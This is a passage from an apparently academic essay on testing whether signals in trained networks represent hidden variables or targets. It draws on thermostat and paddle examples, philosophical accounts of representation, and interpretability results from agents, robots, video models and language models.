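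Swapping between balls with different velocities gives a sharper result. Suppose the first ball is at 1 and rising by 1 unit per step, as before, but the second is at 10 and falling by 1. They are still due at 3 and 8. If the network updates the position step by step, swapping only the position signal should make it track a ball that is at 10 and rising. The paddle should then go to 12, which is wrong for both balls. If the network instead guides the paddle with an endpoint worked out in advance, swapping the endpoint signal should send the paddle to 8. The test could settle which of these happens, a question that recordings from the monkeys playing mental pong left open.

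In the last step, the experimenter shows the first ball again and, for simplicity, holds it at 3. A state estimator with a correction weight of 0.6 would go from 8 to 5, then to 3.8 and 3.3. A kitchen timer would fail this step. It runs while nobody is looking at the egg, and turning its dial changes when the cook takes the egg out, but nothing about the egg can correct it. A signal that doesn't recover may still have been a stand-in, since the system might have no way to correct it. The network may also have rejected the new reading as an error because the swap was too large, so the experimenter should try small swaps as well.

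If the variable is regulated, changing the signal also changes the variable. Suppose the room from earlier is at a steady 20 degrees and the thermometer is disconnected. The controller sets the heating to 20 + 4 × (20 − signal) and updates the signal using an accurate model of the room. The experimenter changes the signal from 20 to 23, so the controller cuts the heating. Half an hour later, the signal has fallen to 20.2 and the room has cooled to 18.4. When the thermometer is reconnected, the signal should move to 18.4. If it returned to 20, it would be restoring its old value instead of following the room's temperature.

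### Swaps that work by an unused route

Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that a swap can produce exactly the right action through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Two units in a paddle network illustrate their idea. Unit D carries the height at which the ball is due to arrive, 3 in one trial and 8 in the other, but has no effect on the paddle. Unit M affects the paddle with a weight of 2, but is always zero in normal play, when other units guide the paddle. A researcher searching for a direction that moves the paddle when swapped might find one that mixes D and M equally. D differs by 5 between the two trials and M doesn't differ at all, so a swap along the mixed direction adds 2.5 to each. The change in M moves the paddle by 2 × 2.5 = 5 units, from 3 to 8. The swap looks perfect, although the network uses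 neither unit to place the paddle in normal play.

A random direction would rarely mix the two units in this way, so the random controls would not reveal the problem, but replacing D and M completely would. D would go from 3 to 8, M would stay at zero, and the paddle wouldn't move. Swapping two units and getting a smaller effect than from a swap along one direction within them is a warning sign. The combined test is also partly protected, because the experimenter chooses the direction by training a probe to read the height, not by searching for an effect on the paddle. M never varies, so giving it weight wouldn't help the probe read the height.

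Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that are intuitively good. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their swaps. The first point seems fair, because a trained network rarely divides neatly into units that carry information and units that use it. A pathway may also be idle on one set of trials and important on another, such as trials where the ball bounces. The two-unit example is still a warning, but experimenters can reduce the risk by testing larger swaps and by using trials that weren't used to choose the direction.

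### The causal-mediator objection

Neuroscientists face a similar question about what such results show. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), revised as *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), describes how a neural response r relates to a feature s in four ways, including sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, I(s;r)/H(s). Specificity is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains, I(s;r)/H(r). If a ball is equally likely to arrive at any of eight heights, H(s) is 3 bits. A two-valued signal that shows only whether the ball will arrive in the upper or lower half has a sensitivity of 1/3 and a specificity of 1.

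Invariance means that, once the feature is fixed, the response doesn't depend on other features, such as the ball's colour. A signal that gives the exact height and the colour, and varies with nothing else, scores zero for invariance to colour, even though anyone could still read the height from it.

The fourth relation, functionality, means that later processes use the information. Pohl and colleagues hold that use implies causation, so the best evidence comes from changing the response directly. They cite an experiment in which Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in monkeys that respond most to one direction of motion. The monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Such stimulation resembles writing a value into a signal but is much less precise. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, notes that interventions in the brain alter several variables at once.

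John Krakauer and William Ramsey disagree with this account. They argue that a causal mediator, which only passes an effect along, would explain and predict the same findings equally well (Sprevak and Fallon, *Intro to the Symposium*). They want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computations "consume" the state. In *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, Brooke-Wilson (2019) had also argued that correlation with a stimulus and an effect on behaviour are not enough, even together, to establish representation.

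The governor makes the objection hard to dismiss. Once its arms settle, their angle is sensitive and specific to the engine's speed, doesn't depend on what changed the speed, and controls the valve. Yet "is moved by" could replace "stands in for" in Bechtel's account, and the explanation would still work. If an experimenter swaps a signal while the variable isn't hidden, a causal mediator seems to explain the result as well as a representation does.

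It is harder to call the position signal just a causal mediator when the variable is hidden. Someone who calls it that still has to explain why the signal keeps changing as the unseen ball moves, and why the paddle goes to 12 when the experimenter combines one ball's position with another's velocity. They can describe each step in causal terms, but to predict 12 they need a rule that adds the velocity to the state once for each remaining step. That rule treats the state as a position, so avoiding the word "representation" would not make the explanation simpler.

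### How later computation uses the state

Even then, the content of the signal may be unclear. Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways of thinking about representations: as states that carry information, as states that carry it in a usable form, and as states that the system uses. They don't rank these, because each suits different research. A probe addresses the first two, and a swap addresses the third. But Baker and colleagues warn that showing a causal role doesn't settle what a state is about. For example, researchers still debate what the activity behind a frog's prey-catching represents, decades after the discovery of its bug detectors.

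In the first version of the paddle test, a signal value of 8 could mean that the ball is due at 8, or it could be a command to move the paddle to 8. The experimenter can separate these by training the network to hold the paddle 2 units above the ball when given a cue, and to meet the ball otherwise. When the experimenter then sets the signal to 8 and gives the cue, the paddle will move to 10 if the network uses the signal as the ball's height, or to 8 if the signal directly commands the paddle.

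This begins to show how later computation uses the state, because the same value has different effects depending on the network's task. It also fits Yetman's objection that Harding ties representation too closely to a single task. Having a map of Toronto explains how someone can travel between any two places in the city, and a signal for the ball's height should likewise help with any task that depends on that height.

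Geiger and colleagues describe this kind of use more formally. In their example task, someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A simple circuit solves it with one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and a third that compares the two. If both faces are smiling, the second variable is 1, and setting it to 0 reverses the answer, as if the faces were different. The second variable meets Harding's criteria because it carries information about the faces, the circuit uses it, and it can be wrong.

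The circuit is a causal abstraction of a network if changes to the network's activations have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the circuit's variables. Researchers found this circuit in a trained network, but only after rotating the activation space, because the circuit's variables didn't correspond to separate groups of units. For the paddle, the simple model would have a position, a velocity, a cue and a rule for combining them. We would then test whether swaps in the network have the effects that the model predicts.

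However, causal abstraction can be too easy to find. A circuit might compute whether the shapes match and also compute the final answer directly from all four inputs. It would have no separate variable for the faces, but an analyst could construct one from the two values it does compute, because if the shapes match and the answer is yes, the faces must match too. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that this problem is general. If researchers may recode the activations in any way, any network that solves a task and meets a few other mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task.

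Some of these recodings are too complicated to use in practice, but the result still matters for swaps because an experimenter with enough freedom in choosing how to read and write a signal could make almost any network pass. Freezing a linear readout before the test removes much of that freedom. Geiger and colleagues also consider generalization. A child who really compares the two relations should be able to do so with arrows after learning the task with faces. Similarly, a direction found with balls that travel in straight lines should still work in swaps with balls that bounce.

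So the simplest combined test does not meet Krakauer and Ramsey's demand. It shows that a state that follows the hidden variable also guides the action, but not what happens to the state in between. The mixed-velocity swap and the cue come much closer to meeting the demand, because they show later computation combining the state with other information according to what it stands for. Krakauer and Ramsey might reply that this is evidence of representation only at a higher level than single neurons. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a reply to Pohl and colleagues' 2024 account, accepts cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis but denies that there is compelling evidence for neural ones. The disagreement may be small for the paddle network, because its signal is a direction across 50 units and no single unit has to represent anything.

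Many regulators use their signal for only one thing, which limits what an experimenter can learn about how the signal is used. But even with a thermostat, the experimenter can change the target value. If the experimenter disconnects the thermometer and sets the signal to 18, the controller should turn the heating up when the target is 20 and down when it is 16.

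## Testing a signal that sets the target

A thermostat has a dial that sets its target, but a trained network may hold its target as a signal among its activations, which the experimenter has to find and test. A regulator can have three signals for the same variable: an estimate of its value, the target value, and the error between them. A car's cruise control has all three. Living Control Systems, a publisher of work on perceptual control theory, describes how pressing the "set" button fixes an electrical signal for the desired speed, which the system compares with the speed it senses.

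### Value, target and error

Hiding the variable tests only the estimate directly. If the thermometer fails and the room cools from 21 degrees to 17, the target should stay at 21, so an occlusion test would not distinguish a target signal from one that holds the last reading. The error signal can be right while the variable is hidden only if the estimate is right.

A probe can also fail to distinguish the value from the target, as in Kennaway's simulation, but the experimenter can separate them by making changes too sudden for the controller to counter. The table shows what each signal should read just after such a change, in a room that was at its target of 21 degrees.

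| Sudden change | Estimate | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draught cools the room by 2 degrees | 19 | 21 | +2 |
| Someone raises the target by 2 degrees | 21 | 23 | +2 |
| The room and the target both rise by 2 degrees | 23 | 23 | 0 |

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, ran a similar test on fruit flies. Each fly walked on a ball inside a display, where a bright bar moved as the fly turned, like a distant landmark. Flies in this setting often hold one heading for hundreds of body lengths. Two types of brain cell, EPG and FC2, each have a bump of activity whose position generally follows the heading. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, as if the fly had turned, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump, on average, stayed where it was. The flies then turned back.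 So the EPG cells seem to carry the current heading and the FC2 cells the target. A third type of cell, PFL3, receives both signals and fires according to both. The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly clearly returned to its old heading, because on other trials its target might have changed too.

Adding a fixed amount to a signal may not show whether it is the target, the estimate or the error. In a room with an integral controller and a target of 21, adding 2 to the target, subtracting 2 from the estimate and adding 2 to the error each make the heating rise until the room reaches 23. Holding a signal at a fixed value is more informative. If the experimenter holds the target at 23, the room warms to 23 and stays there. If they hold the error at 2, or the estimate at 19, the heating keeps rising until the heater reaches its limit, because the error stays at 2 however warm the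 room gets.

Mussells Pires and colleagues also used a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two places in the brain. The flies settled on a different heading for each place. The two headings were 166 degrees apart on average, compared with the roughly 180 degrees expected from the distance between the places. If the laser had been holding an error signal steady, the flies would presumably have kept turning.

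### Representations and triggers

A target signal shapes what the system does about the temperature but need not carry information about what the temperature is. Ward calls states that shape behaviour in this way directive, and gives blueprints and furniture assembly instructions as everyday examples. Directive representations can be satisfied or unsatisfied, but not true or false. If the target is 23 degrees and the heater can only warm the room to 20, the target is unsatisfied but not mistaken. The requirement that a signal be able to misrepresent therefore has no obvious equivalent for target signals, and Ward leaves open what it would be.

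On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it meets two conditions. It must make a specific causal contribution to an outcome, meaning roughly that fine changes in the state produce fine changes in the outcome. It must also be able to bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Parts of the cerebellum keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, but they don't represent the throw, because they contribute in the same way to many other actions. An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner meets both conditions, since someone with that intention might go to a shop, a neighbour or the garden.

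A state that reliably produces one particular behaviour is only a trigger, Ward's directive counterpart to Ramsey's receptor. For example, when a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract, and it has no other way of doing so. An ordinary causal explanation of the contraction is enough, and saying that the neuron represents a command adds nothing to it. Ward thinks directive representations are worth mentioning when they help explain how a system gets the same result in changing circumstances.

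Price (2001) also ties representation to explanation but looks for a different kind of flexibility. On one of Ward's readings of Price's book, a system represents goals if it selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions, as when a person raises an arm to greet a friend or to shade their eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's whip-like flagellum can move it towards food or away from danger, and we can't tell from this whether the bacterium has internal representations.

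On another reading, a movement's function must also depend on which internal state caused it. Price's example is the dance that directs bees to nectar. The same flying movements can take bees to different places in different winds, so the function of the movements depends on the dance that prompted them. Ward agrees that the dance is a representation, but for almost the opposite reason: one dance can prompt different movements in different winds and still bring the bees to the same place.

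Price and Ward disagree about an animal with a navigation system that only ever leads it back to its birthplace. Price denies that the system represents a goal, because its movements always have the same function. Ward thinks the system could represent a goal if a single state made the animal swim in water and fly in air. A thermostat with its target sealed at 21 degrees raises the same question. Ward's answer seems better, because whether a system can pursue other goals has little to do with how it pursues this one. It is also easier to test, since an experimenter can alter one state and observe the effects without first deciding what every movement is for.

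### Raising the target from 21 to 23 degrees

The experimenter changes the signal, varies what the system has to do to reach the outcome, and records both the outcome and the actions. The thermometer stays connected because the controller cannot adjust its actions without readings.

Suppose a room has a heater and an air conditioner, and each kilowatt of heating or cooling changes its temperature by 5 degrees. On a cold day, the room would be at 6 degrees without heating, so holding it at 21 takes 3 kilowatts of heating. When the experimenter raises the signal from 21 to 23, the heating increases to 3.4 kilowatts. On a hot day, the room would be at 31 degrees without cooling, so holding it at 21 takes 2 kilowatts of cooling. The same change in the signal reduces the cooling to 1.6 kilowatts. The room settles at 23 degrees on both days.

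Turning the heater up on one day and the air conditioner down on the other both give the room 0.4 kilowatts more net heat than before. A signal that meant only "add 0.4 kilowatts" would therefore have produced the same results. The experimenter needs another case, such as a cold day with a window ajar, when each kilowatt warms the room by only 4 degrees. Holding the room at 21 degrees then takes 3.75 kilowatts and holding it at 23 takes 4.25, a difference of 0.5 rather than 0.4.

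The next table gives the final temperature for three signals that would all pass on the ordinary cold day, assuming that no feedback corrects the signals for heater output and extra heat.

| What the altered signal sets | Cold day | Hot day | Cold day, window ajar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater output of 3.4 kilowatts | 23 | 48 | 19.6 |
| Extra net heat of 0.4 kilowatts | 23 | 23 | 22.6 |
| Target of 23 degrees | 23 | 23 | 23 |

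The signal for extra heat can act through either machine, so it is more than a trigger. By Ward's conditions it might represent an amount of heat, but not a temperature. The window serves the same purpose as a well-chosen disturbance in Powers's test, because it separates two outcomes that otherwise go together. Feedback would also expose the difference, because a controller whose target was still 21 would counteract the extra heat as a disturbance and bring the room back to 21.

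Recording the actions matters because an outcome can stay the same even when the actions don't adjust to the starting point. On the cold day, a heater fixed at 3.4 kilowatts will bring the room to 23 degrees whether it starts at 15 or at 30. Capaday (2022), in *Motor cortex outputs evoked by long-duration microstimulation encode synergistic muscle activation patterns*, found the same thing in the limbs of anaesthetized cats. Earlier researchers had reported that stimulating one point in the motor cortex for about as long as a natural movement lasts could produce what looked like a purposeful action. Capaday put the cat's paw in various starting positions before stimulating, and it ended up in nearly the same place each time. But the pattern of muscle activity hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.92 between the varied starts and the usual one. The paw came to rest where the pull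 of the muscles balanced gravity. By Ward's standard, that point in the cortex looks like a trigger. The flies are a better case because nothing turns a fly passively towards its target, so it has to turn left from some headings and right from others.

### Does a thermostat's dial represent 23 degrees?

A dial that controls both a heater and an air conditioner seems to pass Ward's test. A small turn of the dial changes the temperature slightly, and the system reaches the new temperature by heating or cooling, depending on the weather. If the thermostat has only a heater, the result depends on whether heating at 3 kilowatts and heating at 3.4 kilowatts count as different behaviours.

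Ward discusses the same problem for the heart, which Price and Ward both consider a clear case of something that doesn't represent. A critic could say that the heart qualifies as representing because beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are two ways of circulating the blood. Ward offers two ways to decide which differences count, by the purpose of the explanation or by what uses the state. Neither clearly excludes the thermostat, because an engineer who pays for the electricity will care about the extra 0.4 kilowatts, and the heater responds differently to the two commands.

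Many philosophers who treat representations as signals between a sender and a receiver hold that the more tightly a signal is tied to one action, the more it is like a command. This sounds like the reverse of Ward's view. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind it is. If tight coupling were enough to make something a representation, the heart would be commanding the blood to deliver oxygen.

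Ward's last objection to consider is that the account is too strict. Neuroscientists often say that a brain state represents a motor command or a goal without showing that it can produce more than one behaviour. Ward accepts that the account is "quite revisionary" and thinks scientists should use the word "represent" more sparingly. For regulators, though, the account looks very permissive. Feedback control reaches the same outcome through different actions, so almost any adjustable target in a feedback loop will pass.

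This applies even to Watt's governor. Ward shares van Gelder's doubts about it, and adds that the arms don't represent the valve's opening because they can move the valve in only one way, through the linkage. But suppose an engineer changes the length of a rod in that linkage so that the engine settles at a higher speed. The valve then opens wide under a heavy load and narrows under a light one, which keeps the speed roughly the same. If opening wide and narrowing count as different behaviours, the rod's length represents a speed. Yet the loop around the rod makes all the adjustments, and the rod does nothing flexible. Ward could reply that the same is true of a state in the premotor cortex that produces grasping, since later processing adapts the grip to a slippery or awkward object.

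So the account seems too liberal for anyone who wants representation to distinguish minds from simple machines. Shea's *Representation and Agency* distinguishes outcome-directedness, which we can judge from behaviour, from goal-directedness, which requires internal representations. A thermostat is outcome-directed, but it would be surprising if adding a dial made it goal-directed. Requiring that a system be able to change its own target in response to other information would exclude both the dial and the rod. Even without that requirement, Ward's test distinguishes a signal that sets a temperature from one that sets a heater's output, and an experimenter studying a trained network needs to know which kind a signal is.

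### Redirecting trained agents

An early example comes from Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network steered an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner during training. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location, each as a 16-by-16 grid of activations. When the researchers set just one of these activations to a large positive value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The walls differ from maze to maze, so the agent has to make different moves to reach the location set by the same kind of edit.

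The channels only partly controlled where the network went. The researchers replaced the activations of all 11 channels with those from another maze, then checked the network's most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability per step of taking the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also have used other signals.

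These channels track a visible object, so they may hold an estimate of where the cheese is, which the rest of the network uses to choose a destination, rather than a target. The agent didn't always go to the cheese before the edit, or to the edited location after it, which fits an estimate somewhat better. A cue could distinguish the two, as in the paddle example. If a network had learned to avoid the cheese when given the cue, the agent would move away from a new location written into an estimate, but toward one written into a target.

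*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to separating them. Its models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Early in the network, editing the activations for the object's name changed what the robot was looking for. Editing image activations later in the network changed where it perceived each object, and a still later edit changed the position it reached for. In 60 trials with a real robot, the instruction named one object, such as an apple, while a fixed edit to the name's activations substituted another, such as a banana. The researchers moved the objects and the basket between trials. The robot went for the substituted object every time and put it in the basket in 93 percent of trials.

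This is good evidence by Ward's standard, because the same edit led to a different reach whenever the objects moved. But the edit works much like changing a word in the instruction, so it is closer to setting a target from outside than to finding one the network had set for itself. By contrast, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes activating neurons linked to ideas such as "up" and "slow". These edits changed the height or speed of the robot's movements but not what it was trying to reach, so they look more like triggers.

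A language model's goal can be easy to read from its activations but hard to change by editing them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a model navigate a grid written as text, and a probe could recover the goal's approximate location from the model's activations. The researchers then replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this at a single layer never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts, while doing it at all layers always did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar failure with activations that revealed how settled an agent was on its next action. Targeted edits produced the intended action in 3.6 percent of cases, no more often than random edits. The activations may still play a part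 in choosing the action, since the information may be spread across layers or the edits may have been too crude. But until an edit reliably changes the outcome, an experimenter can't test whether the system would reach the new outcome in more than one way.

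## Results from trained agents, video models and language models

Few researchers have looked inside a trained network while a reading it relies on was missing. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) contrasted people, who keep track of an object after it passes behind another, with the image-recognition networks of the time, which analysed each frame separately and so kept no record of hidden objects. *MEMBOT* (2025), a paper on robots with intermittent sensing, found only a limited number of studies that focused on sensor dropout. Agents are the best place to start because their actions affect the variables they sense, whereas video and language models usually only predict.

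### Agents that rarely see, or never do

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, trained a network to move a cart so that a pole hinged to it swung upright and balanced. The pole's angle and the cart's position are regulated variables. At each step, the network's policy, the part that chooses actions, received a true observation with probability p. Otherwise it received a prediction that a second part, the model, made from the previous observation and action. The policy's input did not indicate which kind it was. Training rewarded control of the pole but not the accuracy of the predictions. The network still solved the task when p was 10 percent, and it did so about half the time when p was 5 percent.

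The guess is designed to replace the missing reading and guide the action, but it may not be accurate. Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the learned model and then moved them to the real cart. The best policy could swing the pole up but balance it only briefly. In one learned model, the pole came to rest at a tilt. The researchers also showed that a controller designed for a randomly chosen model can often balance the pole on the real cart if the pole is already upright, which is an easier task. Good control while readings are missing is therefore weak evidence that the signal is accurate, and an experimenter has to compare the signal with the variable.

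In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied agents that had no vision and sensed only their own position and heading. The agents had to reach a given point in simulated houses they had never visited. They succeeded 95.1 percent of the time, with a path efficiency of 62.9 on a scale where 100 means always succeeding by the shortest path. Success fell to almost zero when the researchers limited the agents' memory to the latest step, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

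The researchers then copied an agent's final memory into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and reached an efficiency of 85.0. The memory contributed only about 13 of those points, which is the gap between this agent and second agents that started with an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The memory was just as useful for the return journey. A separately trained decoder could also draw floor plans from the memory. These overlapped the true plans by 32.5 percent on average, compared with 12.5 percent for plans drawn from an untrained network's memory.

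This is good evidence that the agents stored and used information about walls they could not see. But walls don't move, so a record of old collisions never goes out of date. The agents were also regulating their distance from the goal, not the walls, and they could always work out that distance from their inputs. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of similar maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that maps develop only when training offers no easier solution. If so, a network with good sensors may never learn a stand-in.

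### Robots that lose a sensor

In more recent work, the missing reading is often of something that moves. For example, a walking robot learning to dribble a football keeps losing sight of the ball. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) gave such a robot a recurrent state that works like a state estimator and takes sightings of the ball as its readings. After 30 minutes of practice, the robot scored on every attempt, while a policy without memory never scored.

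The comparison doesn't show that the state followed the hidden ball. Whenever the ball was out of view, the memoryless policy received a placeholder instead of a position, so a memory that only stored the last seen position might also have outperformed it. Gao and colleagues chose not to use overhead cameras, so on the real robot they had no record of the hidden ball's position to compare with the estimate.

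In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside the controller of a simulated humanoid that earns reward for walking at a commanded speed. The controller has a recurrent memory and senses the humanoid's joints, tilt and rotation, but it has no sensor for speed or for the ground ahead. Linear probes on the last layer before the action had an R² of 0.76 for the body's velocity, 0.54 for the heights of the surrounding terrain and 0.66 for the slope ahead.

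The velocity result matters most here because the robot regulates velocity. However, velocity is only partly separated from the current readings. While a foot is planted, the joint movements of that leg indicate a good deal about the body's speed, so part of the 0.76 may come from those readings. A probe trained on them alone would show how much the memory adds. Training also required the memory to reconstruct velocity and terrain through a separate output, much as some of the mental pong networks had to report the hidden ball. But that output doesn't feed the action, and the layers between the memory and the action received no direct training from it.

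Separate probes trained to predict the network's own reconstructions instead of the true values scored higher, at 0.88 for velocity and 0.92 for terrain height. So the layer that sets the action seems to carry the network's estimate, including its errors. These were large when the robot first hit a stair. The true slope was about 17 degrees, but the estimate was 10 degrees at first contact, rose above 28 less than half a second later, and then moved back towards the true value. Pan and colleagues also let the network run for a second on its own reconstructed observations, rather like Grush's emulator. During steady climbing the reconstructed legs kept alternating, but just after an unexpected collision the reconstructed robot lost its balance. The researchers did not edit the estimate to see whether the gait would change.

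*CAP* (2026) covered a humanoid robot's camera, a rough substitute for such an edit. The robot climbed four stairs blind and then stepped onto flat ground. The controller's internal estimate apparently still indicated stairs, and the robot took one more high step before walking normally. A version trained without random omissions of this estimate kept the timing of its stair gait for two steps. This looks like a misrepresentation guiding action, although the evidence is the robot's gait, not a readout of the estimate.

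Only one of the agent experiments used a fixed readout. In *ALER* (2026), an agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and needs it later to choose a turn. The researchers trained probes on the visible cue and applied them, without refitting, at four later positions where they had hidden it. This is the right procedure, but the cue does not change, so a network that holds the last reading would pass. In a harder maze, where rules alter what the cue means, a probe on one internal state recovered the original cue 98 percent of the time but the correct turn, which is the up-to-date value the agent needed, only 70 percent of the time.

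Other experiments measured only behaviour, so they do not identify the internal signal responsible for it. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes agents that learned to stop at a rewarded place without landmarks. They remained accurate at speeds they had not encountered in training, which rules out counting time as their strategy. In *REAL* (2026), a four-legged robot crossed obstacles despite losing its vision a metre before reaching them.

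Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained the agents whose task most resembles a thermostat's. Each agent has to find its way around, and it is rewarded only for keeping its food, drink, energy and health above half their maximum values. But the agents can always see these four levels. The researchers instead decoded the agent's position, which it does not regulate, in agents also trained to report it. No one has yet hidden the food level and looked for it in the recurrent state.

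### Hidden objects in video models

Video models have been tested more thoroughly, but only on prediction. The usual behavioural test compares a possible video with an impossible one, such as a video of a ball vanishing behind a screen. A model passes if its prediction error, which researchers call surprise, is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50 percent. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, found that V-JEPA, a model trained to fill in masked parts of videos, had significantly higher prediction error for implausible events. In a 2025 evaluation, its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 87.2 percent on the 2019 IntPhys benchmark.

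In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) studied what information V-JEPA 2 keeps about a hidden object. The model has an encoder that turns visible video into activations and a predictor that estimates the activations for hidden regions. The researchers rendered pairs of scenes that were identical until a moving ball entered a hidden strip. In one scene the ball continued, and in the other it vanished. They gave the predictor only the visible part of each video and checked whether its output for the strip was closer to the encoder's activations for the scene with the ball or the scene without it. Each result covers 60 scenes, and a control used scenes that never contained a ball.

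In the version of V-JEPA 2 that scores best on IntPhys, the output was closer to the scene with the ball in 92 percent of cases at the moment the ball was hidden, and in 0 percent about a quarter of a second later. The share was somewhat higher for a stationary ball, averaging 41 percent from half a second onwards. Copying the last view would have scored 97 percent.

The result depended heavily on how the experimenters hid the ball. In the main test, the rest of the frame stayed visible, whereas the model's original training had masked about 90 percent of it. When Xie and Alanwar masked that much and hid the ball's strip throughout the clip, the same version kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, although the smallest and largest versions still lost it. They suggest that when most of the frame is visible, the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring patches at the same instant and makes little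 use of earlier frames. Running only one of these tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about that version.

Xie and Alanwar also compared a probe trained on the encoder's activations with one trained on the predictor's output. The first probe detected a visible ball perfectly. When they applied it unchanged to the predictor's output for a ball inside a closed box, it found the ball in 2 percent of scenes after half a second and in none later. The second probe could tell those scenes from the controls at least 99 percent of the time. So the output still contained a trace of what had happened, but not in the form that had indicated a visible ball. Someone who tried only the second probe might have reported that the model remembers the ball.

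Further training changed what the predictor kept, but the resulting signal did not always follow the ball. After training on natural video in which part of the frame disappeared midway, the predictor's output at 0.8 seconds was closest to a scene where the ball had stopped at the point of hiding in 77 percent of cases, and to the scene where it kept moving in 18 percent. The predictor had learned to hold the last position. After 3,000 steps of training on balls in boxes, the score for a ball in a moving box rose from 5 percent or less to 100 percent. But in the test without a box, this predictor kept indicating a ball for some time even when the end of the clip showed an empty strip, so its correction weight, in the terms used for false readings, was too low.

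Cosmos, a model that predicts the next piece of a video, had a similar limit. After two seconds, it still predicted a ball in the box in 87 percent of scenes where the box was stationary, but in only 23 percent where the box moved. The control was a ball that left the frame just as the box closed. When the moving box was compared only with a box that had never held a ball, Cosmos also appeared to retain the information that the moving box held one, because it predicted a ball somewhere in the scene.

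The surprise scores of these models do not show whether they have such a signal. In Xie and Alanwar's own evaluation, the training with boxes raised V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. Training without hidden contents raised it to about 94 percent, yet left the model unable to keep a ball in a box. Even training on objects that jumped to random places in every frame raised the score to 88.7 percent, perhaps because it made jumps in the test videos less surprising. On IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark released in 2025, the model trained on boxes scored about the same as the original (51.2 to 54.2 percent, compared with 52.8 to 54.0), although only the model trained on boxes kept track of the hidden ball.

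Nothing acts on the predictor's output in these experiments. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, the variant used to plan robot movements, whose errors about hidden objects could lead to wrong actions. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), robot policies must find and handle covered or enclosed objects, but the tests measure the robot's actions and not its internal signals.

### Old readings that stay in the context

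Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose a further difficulty because they can go back to earlier words directly, whereas a recurrent network has to compress the past into a state of fixed size. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that a transformer's memory grows with every input and that an input is lost only when it falls outside the context window. Until then, any later position in the text can read its stored activations through an operation called attention.

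Suppose a text gives a room's temperature as 20 degrees and then reports five changes, one per line: up 2, down 1, up 3, down 2, up 1. It never gives the final temperature, which is 23. A model that answers "23" may have updated an estimate after every line, as a state estimator would. Or it may have added up all six numbers when the question came, without keeping a running estimate. A probe that finds "23" in the activations at the end of the question can't distinguish these two methods.

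Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found strong evidence of calculation on demand. They gave CodeLlama-13B texts that describe seven boxes and their contents, list operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and end with a sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last word. Probes trained to identify which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30 percent of the time, against about 12 percent by chance. Probes trained to identify whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The researchers also could not read the boxes' final contents from the activations at the operations. The model apparently collected the relevant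 facts only after the text named the box in question.

The researchers also checked whether the model applied the operations one after another across its layers. If it did, the box's earlier contents should appear in earlier layers than its final contents. Both appeared at about the same depth, which suggests that the model processed the operations in parallel.

When Tang and colleagues replaced the activations at the last word with those from a text that had the objects in a different order, the model named the objects at the corresponding positions in the original text. The activations at that stage therefore carried a pointer to a place in the context, not the object itself. When an object was removed from a box, the model attached a tag that suppressed the object's name everywhere, not only for the box it had left. From this, the researchers predicted mistakes that they then confirmed,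 and cancelling the tag corrected some of them. A model that kept an updated record of each box should not make such mistakes.

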